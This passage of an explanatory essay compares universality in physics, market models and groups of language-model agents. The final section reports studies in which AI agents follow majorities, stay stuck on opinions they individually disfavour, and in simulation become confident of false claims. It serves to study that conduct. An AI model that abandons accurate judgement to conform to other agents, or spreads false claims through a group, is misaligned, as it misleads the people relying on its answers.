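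A demonstration that details do not matter can be very general and still give the wrong result. In mean-field theory, an approximation much older than renormalization, every spin responds to the average of the whole system instead of to its neighbours. The theory gives a critical exponent β of 1/2 for fluids and magnets of every kind, in any number of dimensions. Real three-dimensional fluids have a β of about 0.33, because their fluctuations are too strong for the approximation.

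Franklin thinks only one of the two main approaches to renormalization provides the missing link. The other, the real-space approach, starts from a model of a magnet and groups its spins into blocks. It can show that some details of the magnet are irrelevant, such as whether spins also influence their next-nearest neighbours, but not that a fluid, which has no spins, will behave the same way. Franklin does not think that reading the spins as full and empty cells closes this gap, because that translation is not a result of renormalization and real molecules can do much more than occupy a cell or leave it empty. Applying the magnet's exponents to fluids because fluids are in the same class would assume universality instead of explaining it.

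The field-theoretic approach does not start from spins. It describes a system by the local value φ(x) of its order parameter, averaged over a region much larger than an atom but much smaller than the largest fluctuations. For a magnet φ is the local magnetization, and for a fluid it is the local density, measured from a reference value. The energy function is

H = ∫ [ ½ζ²|∇φ|² + ½θφ² + (η/24)φ⁴ ] dᵈx

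where d is the number of dimensions. The first term is the cost of differences between neighbouring regions, and the other two determine which values of φ are favourable. A particular substance will also have terms with higher powers, such as φ⁶ and φ⁸, whose sizes depend on its molecules.

To see which terms matter, we can rescale lengths by a factor b and adjust φ so that the first term stays the same. This requires multiplying φ by b^((d−2)/2). The coefficient of φᵖ is then multiplied by bʸ, where

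y = d − p(d − 2)/2

In three dimensions, y is 1 for φ⁴, 0 for φ⁶ and −1 for φ⁸. With b = 2, the coefficient of φ⁸ halves in every round, and those of higher powers shrink faster. φ⁶ is borderline, but a closer calculation indicates that its coefficient shrinks too. Odd powers drop out if φ and −φ are equivalent. This equivalence is exact for the Ising model without a field and approximate for fluids near their critical point.

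None of these steps mentions atoms or spins, so the result covers every three-dimensional system whose energy has this form. The exponents that physicists derive from it depend only on d and on the number of components n of the order parameter. For example, the exponent α, which governs how the heat capacity changes near the critical point, is in a first approximation

α ≈ (4 − n)(4 − d) / (2(n + 8))

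For n = 1 and d = 3 this gives about 0.17, compared with an accurate value of 0.11. Further terms improve the estimate, but they too contain only n and d.

Counting powers eliminates no terms in two dimensions, where y equals 2 for every power, so physicists need other methods to show that most details of a flat grid are irrelevant. Franklin also acknowledges that in practice nobody can write down the higher terms for most real fluids. We know that the differences between fluids such as water and xenon would fade, but not which terms represent them.

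There is indirect evidence that terms in the energy function can represent such differences. In some magnets, the spins can point in any direction but slightly prefer one axis. At some distance from its critical temperature, such a magnet behaves as if there were no preference. But the preference is a relevant detail, so it grows with each round, and closer to the critical temperature the magnet switches to the exponents of the Ising class. Physicists call this crossover, and can connect the term responsible to a known property of the material. Franklin concludes that field theory explains universality by identifying what the systems share and showing that it is sufficient. The complete picture, with a known path for every real substance, is available only in principle.

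One could object that the choice of φ alone explains the shared behaviour, since it puts the fluid and the magnet into the same form from the start. Franklin rightly answers that describing two systems by the same kind of quantity does not show that their remaining differences are irrelevant, and that the calculation is needed to show this. But the calculation depends on the description being correct. For fluids, the best evidence for the description is that their measured exponents agree with the predicted ones. Anyone who applies the argument to a new kind of system has to justify the description for that system.

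### Link uncertainty

Outside physics, this connection is often the weakest part of an explanation. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* introduces the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to explain. Sullivan argues that link uncertainty limits our understanding much more than ignorance of how the model works inside.

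The first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of agent occupy squares on a board, and an agent moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own type. After many moves, the board usually divides into large areas of one type. The model works the same way on a computer or with coins on a chequerboard. It shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences, without any institution enforcing it. But to explain why a real city is segregated, we also need evidence about why its residents moved, and researchers gathered some only years later. If discrimination by landlords and banks had caused all actual segregation, the model would still produce the same pattern on the board, but it would not explain segregation in any city.

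Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally hard to interpret. One learned to recognize skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles need treatment. Another, called Deep Patient, used the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 diseases. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence about the patient. The network may therefore have partly learned when doctors order tests rather than what causes disease.

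The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from pictures on dating sites. Given several pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified which was which 91 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both faces and orientation. But the network also responded to grooming and to how people pose for such pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Its accuracy therefore does little to support the theory.

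This comparison shows that equally opaque models can differ greatly in what they help us understand. Looking inside a model may still matter, because it could reveal a bad link. Sullivan mentions a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a flaw researchers can detect by checking which parts of a picture affect the answer. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's comparison with simple scientific models and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological, meaning that they capture regularities in data without representing what produces them. If Jensen is right, evidence that a network's predictions are reliable would still not tell us about a mechanism.

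If a model and its target share a universality class, that could link them even when the model is badly wrong about the parts. Rice accepts a shared class as a justification for using a distorted model. In *Leveraging Distortions* (2021), he argues that idealization often runs through a whole model, not just its unimportant parts. Physicists, for instance, use several models of the atomic nucleus that contradict each other, so the models cannot all be accurate. Scientists can still accept what they learn from such a model without accepting the model itself. But appealing to a shared class only shifts the link uncertainty, because we then need evidence that the model and its target are both in the class.

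Sticker offers three tests for whether a pattern belongs to the world or only to our description of it. The pattern should survive changes that nobody chose with it in mind, appear in models built on different principles, and support correct predictions about conditions outside the original data. A curve fitted to past share prices may match them perfectly and still fail all three. Sticker holds that passing all three tests is enough, which seems too strong, because a pattern could pass every test that anyone has tried and fail the next. Sticker's own comparison with the eye's blind spot supports this caution, since we do not see a gap where the retina has no receptors, and similarly nothing in a model shows what it omits.

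### Which questions can we answer?

Traffic helps separate what we understand from what we don't, because we can know both the general pattern and the individual drivers. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive at a steady speed around a circular track 230 metres long. Nothing blocked the track, but a jam still formed and moved backwards through the line of cars.

In a standard model of such jams, a driver with speed v and a gap g to the car ahead accelerates at a rate of

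a [V(g) − v]

where V(g) is the speed that the driver considers right for that gap and a measures how quickly the driver adjusts. If all the cars are evenly spaced, small disturbances grow into jams when

V′(g) > a/2

where V′ is how much the desired speed rises with each extra metre of gap. Suppose drivers want to go 1 metre per second faster for each extra metre. If a is 1 per second, the condition holds and jams form. If a is 3 per second, disturbances die out. V′ is small when the cars are far apart, since drivers on an open road already travel as fast as they want to, so light traffic is stable too.

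| Question | Does this explanation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Would jams still form if we replaced the cars? | Yes, if the new drivers respond in a similar way |
| What kind of change would end the pattern? | Yes: faster adjustment, or enough extra space |
| At what density will jams begin on this road? | Only once we have measured a and V there |
| Why did this jam form at a quarter past eight? | No |
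| Which driver started it? | No |
| Does any one car need repair? | No |

The third question is easy to overlook. Knowing what a pattern depends on tells us what could end it, but often not how large a change that would take. Similarly, a fluid's universality class does not determine its critical temperature, so someone who knew only the class could not say how close the fluid was to its critical point. Anyone responsible for keeping a system away from a dangerous transition needs to know how close it is, and usually has to find out by studying that particular system.

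A video of the track might show what started a particular jam, such as one driver braking a little harder than the others. But above the threshold almost any disturbance will grow, so if that driver had not braked, someone else's small mistake would probably have caused a similar jam. Identifying the driver explains this jam but not why jams keep forming, and replacing that driver would do little to prevent the next one. To prevent jams, we would have to change how drivers in general respond, or how many cars are on the track.

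An investigation of a market crash may need both kinds of knowledge. If many trading programs follow each other closely, order records may show which one sold first, which could help decide who is liable. Banning that program might do little to prevent another crash if any of the others could start one. But if one program is large enough to move the price by itself, investigators have to identify it to explain even the general pattern.

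## Do populations of traders and trading rules form universality classes?

Traders follow thousands of different rules, yet large orders seem to move prices according to the same mathematical law on almost every stock researchers have tested. This is the best evidence that different, self-interested traders can share a large-scale behaviour, although physicists still disagree about the cause. Two simplified market models show how such claims can go wrong. In the minority game, which details of the traders matter depends on the size of the population. The Johansen–Ledoit–Sornette model treats crashes as phase transitions, but real crashes do not share a critical exponent.

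### The minority game

The economist Brian Arthur imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if at most 60 of them come. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go, and the bar is packed. In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified this problem into the minority game, which physicists have since used as a toy model of a market. *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets*, by Galla, Mosetti and Zhang, reviews the results.

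In each round, an odd number N of traders each buy (+1) or sell (−1), and whoever is in the minority wins. The sum of their choices, A, is the surplus of buyers over sellers, and the logarithm of the price moves in proportion to it. The traders know only which side won each of the last M rounds. There are 2^M such histories, and a strategy table gives a choice for each one. Every trader starts with a few tables of random entries, usually two, and keeps them for the whole game. If M is 2, a trader might have these:

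| Winners of the last two rounds | Table 1 | Table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| buyers, buyers | sell | buy |
| buyers, sellers | buy | buy |
| sellers, buyers | sell | sell |
| sellers, sellers | buy | sell |

Traders adapt by using whichever of their tables has the higher score. After each round, the score U of every table changes, whether or not its owner used it:

U(t+1) = U(t) − a A(t)

where a is the choice the table recommended. Suppose buyers won the last two rounds, and in this round buyers outnumber sellers by 7. Table 1 recommended selling, so it gains 7 points, and Table 2 loses 7. There are only 16 possible tables when M is 2, but more than four billion when M is 5, so even a large population can consist of traders who are nearly all different.

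The usual measure of the traders' collective behaviour is the scaled volatility, the average of A² divided by N. If everyone chose at random, A² would average N, so the scaled volatility would be 1. Lower values mean that the two sides are more evenly balanced and more traders win. Early simulations indicated that the scaled volatility depends on memory and population only through the ratio

α = 2^M / N

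So 101 traders who remember five rounds should behave like 3,232 traders who remember ten, because α is about 0.32 in both cases.

When α is large, there are few traders for the number of histories, their choices are almost unrelated, and the scaled volatility is close to 1. As α falls, the traders begin to offset each other, although they neither communicate nor try to help each other. The scaled volatility reaches a minimum at a critical ratio of about 0.337. Challet and Marsili's *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* uses formulas for games with two tables per trader that imply a minimum of about 0.114 for a large population. With a memory of ten rounds, the critical ratio corresponds to about 3,035 traders. The typical surplus of buyers or sellers is then √(0.114 × 3,035), or about 19, whereas random choices would produce a surplus of about 55.

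Below the critical ratio, many traders have tables that give the same choice for the same history, so they switch sides together. If a tenth of the 3,035 traders moved as a block while the rest chose at random, the scaled volatility would be about 31. In this range, adding traders without lengthening their memory makes the market less stable.

### Does the history have to be real?

In 1998 Cavagna's *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* tested whether the traders, who seem to learn from the past, need the real history. In each round, all the traders looked up the same random string of bits in their tables instead of the real history, and the scores still rewarded tables that had picked the winning side. In simulations with up to 101 traders, the volatility was the same as with the real history, including the dip below the random benchmark. The coordination disappeared when each trader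 received a different false history. Cavagna concluded that the traders need to share the same information, but it does not have to be true.

Challet and Marsili soon showed that this conclusion fails above the critical ratio. There, buyers win more often than sellers after some histories and less often after others. Each outcome becomes part of the next history, so some histories occur more often than others, whereas Cavagna's random bits made them all equally common. Having fewer common histories is like having a smaller α, which in this range lowers the volatility, so the real game is less volatile than the random one. Random histories would give the right answer if they occurred with the same frequencies as in the real game, but those frequencies depend on all the traders' tables, so a modeller cannot know them before solving the game.

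Below the critical ratio, neither side has an advantage after any history, and Challet and Marsili agreed with Cavagna that using the real history makes no difference there. Ho, Man and colleagues, in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, then simulated up to 3,232 traders and found a difference in this range too. When α is below about 0.2, the game is more volatile with real histories than with random ones, and the gap widens as the population grows. Variation between runs had hidden this gap in simulations with 101 traders.

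The extra volatility comes from a cycle. In this range, each real history tends to recur once every 2^M rounds, with buyers winning one time and sellers the next. After two passes, each table's gains and losses cancel, so all the tables have nearly the same score again. Traders then switch tables easily, and large crowds switch at once. Random histories do not produce this cycle, so the scores drift further apart and traders keep using the same table for longer.

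These simulations also show that the original scaling result fails for α below about 0.1, where the volatility of the real game no longer depends only on the ratio of M and N.

In 2005 Ton Coolen derived mathematically that real and false histories give the same results below the critical ratio. Ho, Man and colleagues replied in *Comment on 'Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories'* that the derivation assumes correlations in the history die out in far fewer rounds than there are traders. The cycle makes these correlations last much longer, so the derivation does not apply to the range in dispute.

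The traders' initial scores make a lasting difference only below the critical ratio. Heimel and De Martino report in *Broken ergodicity and memory in the minority game* that in this range, traders who start with no preference between their tables end up in a highly volatile market, while traders who start with strong preferences end up in a relatively calm one. This dependence disappears if traders gradually forget old scores, according to *Stylized facts in minority games with memory*.

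| Detail | α above 0.34 | α below 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Real or random history | matters | matters below about 0.2, in large populations |
| Initial scores | do not matter | matter, unless traders forget |

A detail that is irrelevant in one range may therefore matter in another. Larger populations are not always less sensitive to detail. In the central limit theorem, adding components makes skewness fade, but in the minority game, adding traders with the same memory lowers α and can make both the history and the initial scores start to matter.

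The game's universality is also narrower than the variety of its tables suggests, because all the traders score their tables in the same way and want the same thing. Galla and colleagues describe a version that instead rewards traders for the price move in the following round. This version alternates between minority and majority behaviour and has phases that resemble price bubbles.

The basic game also fails to reproduce some well-known features of real markets. Its price changes usually follow a bell curve, whereas in real markets extreme changes are much more common and large changes tend to follow one another. Letting traders sit out a round can produce both features near the critical ratio. But in these simulations, the range of conditions that produces them shrinks as the population grows, so a very large market would have to be close to critical to show them.

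### Crashes without a common exponent

In 2000, Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Didier Sornette published a model that makes a more direct comparison with magnets. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall, 2017) analyses how the model works and what it can explain.

The model starts with investors who know that a crash is possible but hold a share anyway because its price is rising fast enough to compensate them. Its hazard rate h(t) is the chance per unit of time that a crash happens, given that it has not happened yet. The price before the crash follows

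log [p(t)/p(t₀)] = k ∫ h(τ) dτ

where the integral runs from t₀ to t and k is a constant. Suppose a crash would cut the price by 20 per cent. If the chance of a crash is 1 per cent a day, the price has to rise by about 0.2 per cent on each day without one for investors to break even on average. If the chance is 10 per cent, it has to rise by about 2 per cent. The price therefore climbs faster as a crash becomes more likely.

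To explain why the hazard changes, the model places traders on a lattice, where each one is in a "buy" or a "sell" state and tends to imitate its neighbours, like a spin in the Ising model. A crash occurs when a large group suddenly sells together. A magnet's response to a weak field grows as a power law near its critical temperature, and Johansen and colleagues assumed that the hazard rate grows in the same way near a critical time t꜀:

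h(t) ≈ B |t꜀ − t|^(−α)

Here α is an exponent between 0 and 1, unrelated to the ratio in the minority game. The formula was not derived from the traders' behaviour.

Prices often swing up and down faster and faster before a crash. A power law has such swings if its exponent is a complex number, and the price then follows

log p(t) ≈ log p꜀ − (t꜀ − t)^β { C₀ + C₁ cos[ω log(t꜀ − t) + φ] }

where β is 1 minus the real part of α, p꜀ is the price at the critical time, and C₀, C₁ and φ are constants. The swings are called log-periodic because they are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left. If ω is about 9, each swing takes half as long as the one before, so peaks might occur 80, 40, 20 and 10 days before the critical time. Such swings are typical of hierarchical networks, in which some traders influence many more people than others do.

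If crashes formed a universality class in the strict sense, they would have the same β. Johansen and colleagues expected comparable values if large crashes were critical points with the same background. Their values for the crashes of 1987 and 1997 differ by less than 5 per cent, but the value for 1929 differs substantially. Jhun and colleagues also cite a study that fitted the formula to 88 years of Dow Jones data and found that β did not cluster around any value. They conclude that crashes neither belong to the Ising class nor form a strict class of their own.

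Crashes could still form a class in the broad sense. Jhun and colleagues propose that all crashes share the log-periodic pattern. Renormalization would take different markets to different fixed points, but every one of those fixed points would produce log-periodic swings. This weaker claim allows β to differ between crashes, so we cannot use it to predict β for the next one.

Jhun and colleagues think the model's main achievement is explaining why crashes can happen without an outside event to coordinate the sellers. If imitation links traders at every scale, from individuals to firms to groups of firms, a small disturbance can spread through the whole market. They regard the model as a minimal one in Batterman and Rice's sense. But they also consider its explanation causal, because changing the network of influence, which a regulator might be able to do, would change the risk of a crash.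 The explanation also depends partly on features the model shares with real markets, as Lange and Povich would expect. Traders in both imitate one another, and some are much more influential than others.

The evidence that real crashes happen this way is weaker. The price formula has seven adjustable constants, including t꜀, and its designers put the swings in because they had seen them in prices. Its precise log-periodic form can still be tested on other crashes, but a good fit would not show who was imitating whom. Kirill Ilinski objected that speculators may act within minutes and fund managers over years, so they are unlikely to form a single network of rapid imitation. Jhun and colleagues set this objection aside to ask what the model would explain if it were well supported. Sornette has since suggested that the swings may be secondary and that the basic sign of a coming crash is positive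 feedback, in which rising prices attract more buyers. Many mechanisms could produce such feedback.

### The square-root law of price impact

A fund that wants to buy a million shares rarely places a single order. It splits the purchase, known as a metaorder, into many small orders over hours or days. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and the average size of this effect is the metaorder's price impact. For a metaorder of Q shares, it is roughly

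I = Y σ √(Q/V)

where V is the number of shares traded in a day, σ is the typical daily price change and Y is a number close to 1. If Y is 1 and the price typically changes by 2 per cent a day, buying 1 per cent of the daily volume raises it by about 0.2 per cent. Buying four times as much only doubles the impact.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law unusually thoroughly. Most earlier studies used the private records of particular funds, which might not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa obtained every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that let them follow individual trading desks. They counted a desk's consecutive orders in the same direction as one metaorder, and kept stocks with more than 100,000 metaorders. The exchange changed its system in 2015, so they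 analysed the periods before and after separately, which gave 2,299 datasets. They measured the exponent δ in I ∝ Q^δ for each dataset.

The measured exponent δ averaged 0.489 across stocks, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To measure how much of this variation was due to chance, they simulated markets in which δ was exactly 1/2 for every stock and analysed the results in the same way. The exponents measured in the simulation also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. If the simulation is realistic, the true exponents have a standard deviation of only about 0.035 between stocks, since √(0.071² − 0.062²) ≈ 0.035.

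They also measured the exponent separately for 1,293 active traders. The average was 0.493, with a standard deviation of 0.177. Simulated traders with an exponent of exactly 1/2 had a standard deviation of 0.167, so most of this variation could be due to chance too. But the simulated traders' average was 0.521, which differed from the real average by several times the stated errors. The traders have similar exponents, but the evidence that each one's exponent is exactly 1/2 is weaker than it is for stocks.

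The same data are evidence against two theories that predict different exponents for different stocks. One derives the exponent from how often very large metaorders occur, and the other from how often traders split metaorders into very many pieces. In both theories, δ equals a measured tail exponent minus 1. These tail exponents are typically about 1.5, so both theories predict about the right average δ and would have looked successful if only averages had been compared. But the stocks with higher tail exponents did not have higher values of δ.

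Some evidence also comes from outside Japan. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports a test on Apple shares over 178 trading days. The data were anonymous, so the researchers had to reconstruct the metaorders. They fixed the exponent at 1/2 when calibrating the law, so the test did not measure the exponent independently, but a square root did fit better than a straight line or a logarithm.

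*Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) took public records of trades and randomly assigned each trade to one of a set of imaginary traders, for example twenty. The resulting metaorders, about three million in some tests, followed the square-root law with a realistic value of Y. When the researchers randomly changed buys to sells and sells to buys, the impact vanished, so volatility alone did not produce the result. This suggests that the law does not depend on the plan behind a metaorder. The agreement between the 1,293 Tokyo traders may therefore be evidence more about the market's orders as a whole than about each trader's strategy.

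### Why a square root?

One explanation, the latent order book, starts from the orders that people would place if the price moved far enough. Few people are waiting to sell just above the current price, because anyone willing to sell there would probably already have sold. Suppose the number of shares on offer at a distance x above the current price is proportional to x. Raising the price by x then uses up a volume proportional to x², so a purchase of Q shares raises the price by an amount proportional to √Q. This derivation uses no assumption about how buyers choose their trades.

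Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, point out that when a metaorder makes up only a small part of the trading, as most do, the full model predicts that its impact also depends on trading speed. Under the model, spreading the same purchase over ten times as long should reduce its impact by a factor of about 3.2, but in real markets the impact hardly changes.

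Bonart's proposal avoids this problem by starting from the fact that price changes are hard to predict. If the market adjusts so that each investor's effect on the price looks like a random walk, the typical size of that effect grows with the square root of the number of trades, whatever their speed. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this gives the spread of possible effects, not their average. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails is typically about 10, but its average is zero. They also describe a model market in which price changes are unpredictable but the impact of a single metaorder grows roughly as Q^(3/4).

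For the average impact to follow a square root, each further trade must move the price less than the one before. On Bonart's account, this requires the market to recognize roughly when a metaorder began. Bouchaud and colleagues calculate that this is very hard from anonymous buying and selling alone. In one example, a metaorder that makes up 1 per cent of trading becomes detectable only after about a million trades. Real traders have other clues, such as the timing and size of orders, but those who place large orders try to hide these. Bonart's answer is that the market learns to recognize an investor's regular stream of metaorders. If so, a metaorder that comes long after the investor's previous one should not follow the square-root law. Bouchaud and colleagues say that this prediction does not seem to agree with data from their own firm, a hedge fund, but that it needs a closer test. They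 favour an explanation based on the volumes of trading that have to balance.

The square-root law still has no accepted explanation, as *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) also acknowledges. But it is a better case of universality among self-interested traders than the minority game or the crash model, because the traders are real, many of them compete with each other, and the Tokyo study could have found different exponents. The traders form a universality class only in the broad sense, since nobody has shown that their markets flow to a common fixed point.

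The law describes only an average over many metaorders, and the price change during any one of them depends mostly on other trading. A fund needs the number in front of the square root to estimate its costs, but that number varies between stocks and traders. The Tokyo desks all traded under one exchange's rules, and a desk may combine the decisions of several people and programs.

Without an explanation, it is also hard to say what would make the law fail. If Bonart is right, the law depends on investors trading regularly enough for other market participants to recognize them, and a program that placed a single large metaorder and then stopped trading would have a different kind of impact. If the latent order book model is right, the program's habits would matter much less than how other traders' willingness to buy and sell varied with the price. An exchange where new kinds of program were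 replacing existing traders would need to know which of these conditions still held.

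## Do groups of language models form universality classes?

Researchers can put the same language model in the same situation a thousand times, which they can't do with a human trader in a market. They can query one model repeatedly to learn how it responds to others, then connect copies of it and watch what the group does. Equations for magnets describe many of these groups well, but the parameter values differ between language models, and groups with different values often behave differently.

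Physicists have represented opinions as spins since the 1970s. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares a choice between two options on equal terms to an Ising model with no field. If one option has a special status, such as being the status quo, the model needs a bias, which acts as the field. A language-model agent has an "opinion" only in the sense that it gave one of two answers when last asked.

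### One curve for nine models

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) tested ten GPT, Claude and Llama models, all since superseded. Each group consisted of copies of one model, usually 50. Half the agents started with the opinion "k" and half with "z". At each step a program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their opinions, and asked it to choose an opinion to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt gave them no reason to prefer either letter or to agree with each other.

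Let m be the average opinion, which runs from −1 (everyone supports the second option) to +1 (everyone supports the first). For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and is unrelated to the critical exponent β. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If β is 2 and 60 per cent of the group supports one side, the agent joins that side about 69 per cent of the time. When the researchers plotted the probabilities against βm, the data for the nine models fell on one curve. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

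A spin follows the same rule in the Curie–Weiss model, where it responds to the average of all the others, so the theory of that model predicts when a majority will form. Each update moves the average opinion towards tanh(βm) on average, so a large group can settle only where

m = tanh(βm)

An even split, m = 0, is always a solution. For small m, tanh(βm) is approximately βm − (βm)³/3. If β is below 1, this is smaller than m, so a chance majority shrinks. If β is above 1, a small majority grows until the cubic term stops it. At β = 1.1, about three quarters of the agents end up on the same side.

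Unanimity requires a larger β. If everyone agrees, the next agent to answer dissents with probability ½ [1 − tanh β], or roughly e^(−2β). A group of N agents will therefore usually contain a dissenter unless N e^(−2β) is less than 1, so β has to exceed (ln N)/2. This is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Below this value, the group becomes unanimous only through a rare fluctuation, and the average wait for one grows exponentially with N. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Opus and Haiku follow the same curve, but their values of β are on different sides of a threshold.

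### Adding a bias

The program in these experiments randomly swapped the names of the options to cancel any preference for one letter. Swapping did not work when the options were named "yes" and "no", because the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the curve lost its shape.

In a later study, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured the bias instead of removing it. They tested nine newer models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as globalism and nationalism or cats and dogs, and fitted

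P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where h is the field. A field of 0.2 has the same effect on an agent as shifting the average opinion by 0.2. With this second number, almost all the combinations of model and opinion pair fell on one curve.

The theory predicts that a group can get stuck on the side that its members disfavour. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the favoured opinion 69 per cent of the time. But if nearly everyone starts on the other side, about 94 per cent will still be there long afterwards, because the pull of the majority outweighs the bias. This can happen if β is above 1 and

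|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is about 0.27 when β is 2. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B met the condition. To test it, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95 per cent of the agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 opinion pairs for each model. The groups generally stayed there when the formula said they would and returned to the favoured side when it said they would not. This is better evidence for the theory than the fitted curve, because the researchers had measured β and h from individual answers.

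### What a fitted curve can show

The formula with one parameter is equivalent to

log [P/(1 − P)] = 2βm

which is a standard way to describe any choice between two options. Swapping the names also forces the curve to treat both options alike. Many rules that rise smoothly from near 0 to near 1 would look like this after stretching one axis. The failure of GPT-3.5 Turbo shows that the fit was not guaranteed, but the agreement of the other nine models is only weak evidence that they have anything in common beyond following majorities.

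Close to the threshold, the exact curve does not matter. We can replace tanh(βm) with any smooth function that treats both options alike and whose slope is b at m = 0 and falls as m moves away from 0. A majority still forms when b exceeds 1, and its size grows as √(b − 1). This is real universality across rules of behaviour, but it follows from the assumption that every agent sees every other. The same assumption makes mean-field theory give the wrong exponents for real three-dimensional magnets and fluids. An experiment that builds in this assumption cannot show how language models would behave if each saw only a few others.

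The parameter β may also change with group size. In the 2025 study, β fell for most models as groups grew, and dropped below the threshold for unanimity at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. For the newer models in the 2026 study, it held steady or rose. Physicists can extrapolate from small samples of a magnet because the coupling between two atoms does not depend on the magnet's size, but with language models they have to check whether β changes as the group grows. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that the effect of size is non-linear and differs between models, although simulations match mean-field predictions above a critical population size.

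### An Ising exponent without coupling

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed agents on a square grid where each saw only its four nearest neighbours, so that something like the Ising transition was possible. Given its neighbours' states, each agent had to answer "yes" or "no" to say which state it would like to have. De Nobili varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's answers are.

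For each of three small models, the fluctuations of the average opinion peaked at some temperature. In the flat Ising model, the height of this peak grows with the width L of the grid as L^(γ/ν), where γ/ν is 1.75, so doubling the width makes the peak about 3.4 times as high. De Nobili measured this exponent ratio for the language models, and estimated the coupling J and the field h from individual answers with the formula

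log (odds of "yes") = 2(h + Jk)

Here k is the sum of the four neighbours' states and runs from −4 to 4. Both J and h already include the effect of temperature.

| System | γ/ν | Coupling J | Field h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Ising model at its critical point | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 0.35 at the lowest temperature | 2.8 at the lowest temperature |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.75 ± 0.13 | about 0 | falls steeply from 2.7 to almost 0 |
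| Mistral 7B | 2.01 ± 0.04 | 0.1 to 0.2 | starts at 1.3 and falls slowly |

The exponent for Phi-4-mini's groups matches that of the Ising class, but De Nobili regards the match as a coincidence. In the Ising model, the exponent comes from large regions of agreement that form as each spin influences its neighbours. Such regions cannot form without coupling, and Phi-4-mini's agents hardly respond to their neighbours. De Nobili instead attributes their exponent to how abruptly the model's bias disappears as the temperature rises. Someone who had tested only this model and measured only the exponent might have concluded that its groups belong to the Ising class.

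The agents agree because they share a bias. If J is 0 and h is 2.7, each agent independently says "yes" 99.5 per cent of the time, so a grid of 400 agents contains about two dissenters. Even for Llama 3.1, which has the strongest coupling of the three models, the formula gives a 94 per cent chance that an agent at the lowest temperature says "yes" when all four neighbours say "no". De Nobili calls this "consensus by shared preference". The agreement fades as the temperature rises, as magnetic order does, but it fades because each agent's own bias weakens. In the two-dimensional Ising model, even a weak field replaces the sharp transition with a gradual change.

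The exponents may partly reflect how De Nobili combined the data. De Nobili attributes Mistral's exponent of 2 to ordinary random fluctuations, but under the study's definition, random fluctuations among independent agents would give an exponent of 0, meaning that the peak would not grow with the grid. A more likely cause is that De Nobili swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" in half the runs and then pooled the two halves. On a grid 20 sites wide, Mistral's average opinion ended up near 1 in one half and near −0.5 in the other. This gap does not shrink on larger grids, so it is enough to produce an exponent of 2. On a grid 35 sites wide, it would account for about 64 of the reported peak height of roughly 80. The estimates of J and h are more informative than the exponents, and the pooling affects them less, because they come directly from individual answers.

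Other studies also find that bias matters more than who talks to whom. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight models revise the probability they give to a claim after a message from another agent, then used the measured rules to simulate populations of 10,000. Where a population ended up depended on the model's own bias and the wording of the messages, and the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation. A small bias can have a large effect if it always points the same way. If each round raises the average probability by 0.01, a population that starts at 0.2 is close to certainty after 80 rounds. For four of the eight models, the simulated populations became confident of false claims.

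Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, likewise found that the final consensus depended strongly on the topic and the models' biases and hardly at all on the starting opinions. The network affected how quickly the agents agreed but had little effect on their final opinion, which depended on the language model. This is nearly the reverse of magnets, whose exponents depend on how the components are arranged in space and not on the material.

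### Predicting ten thousand communities

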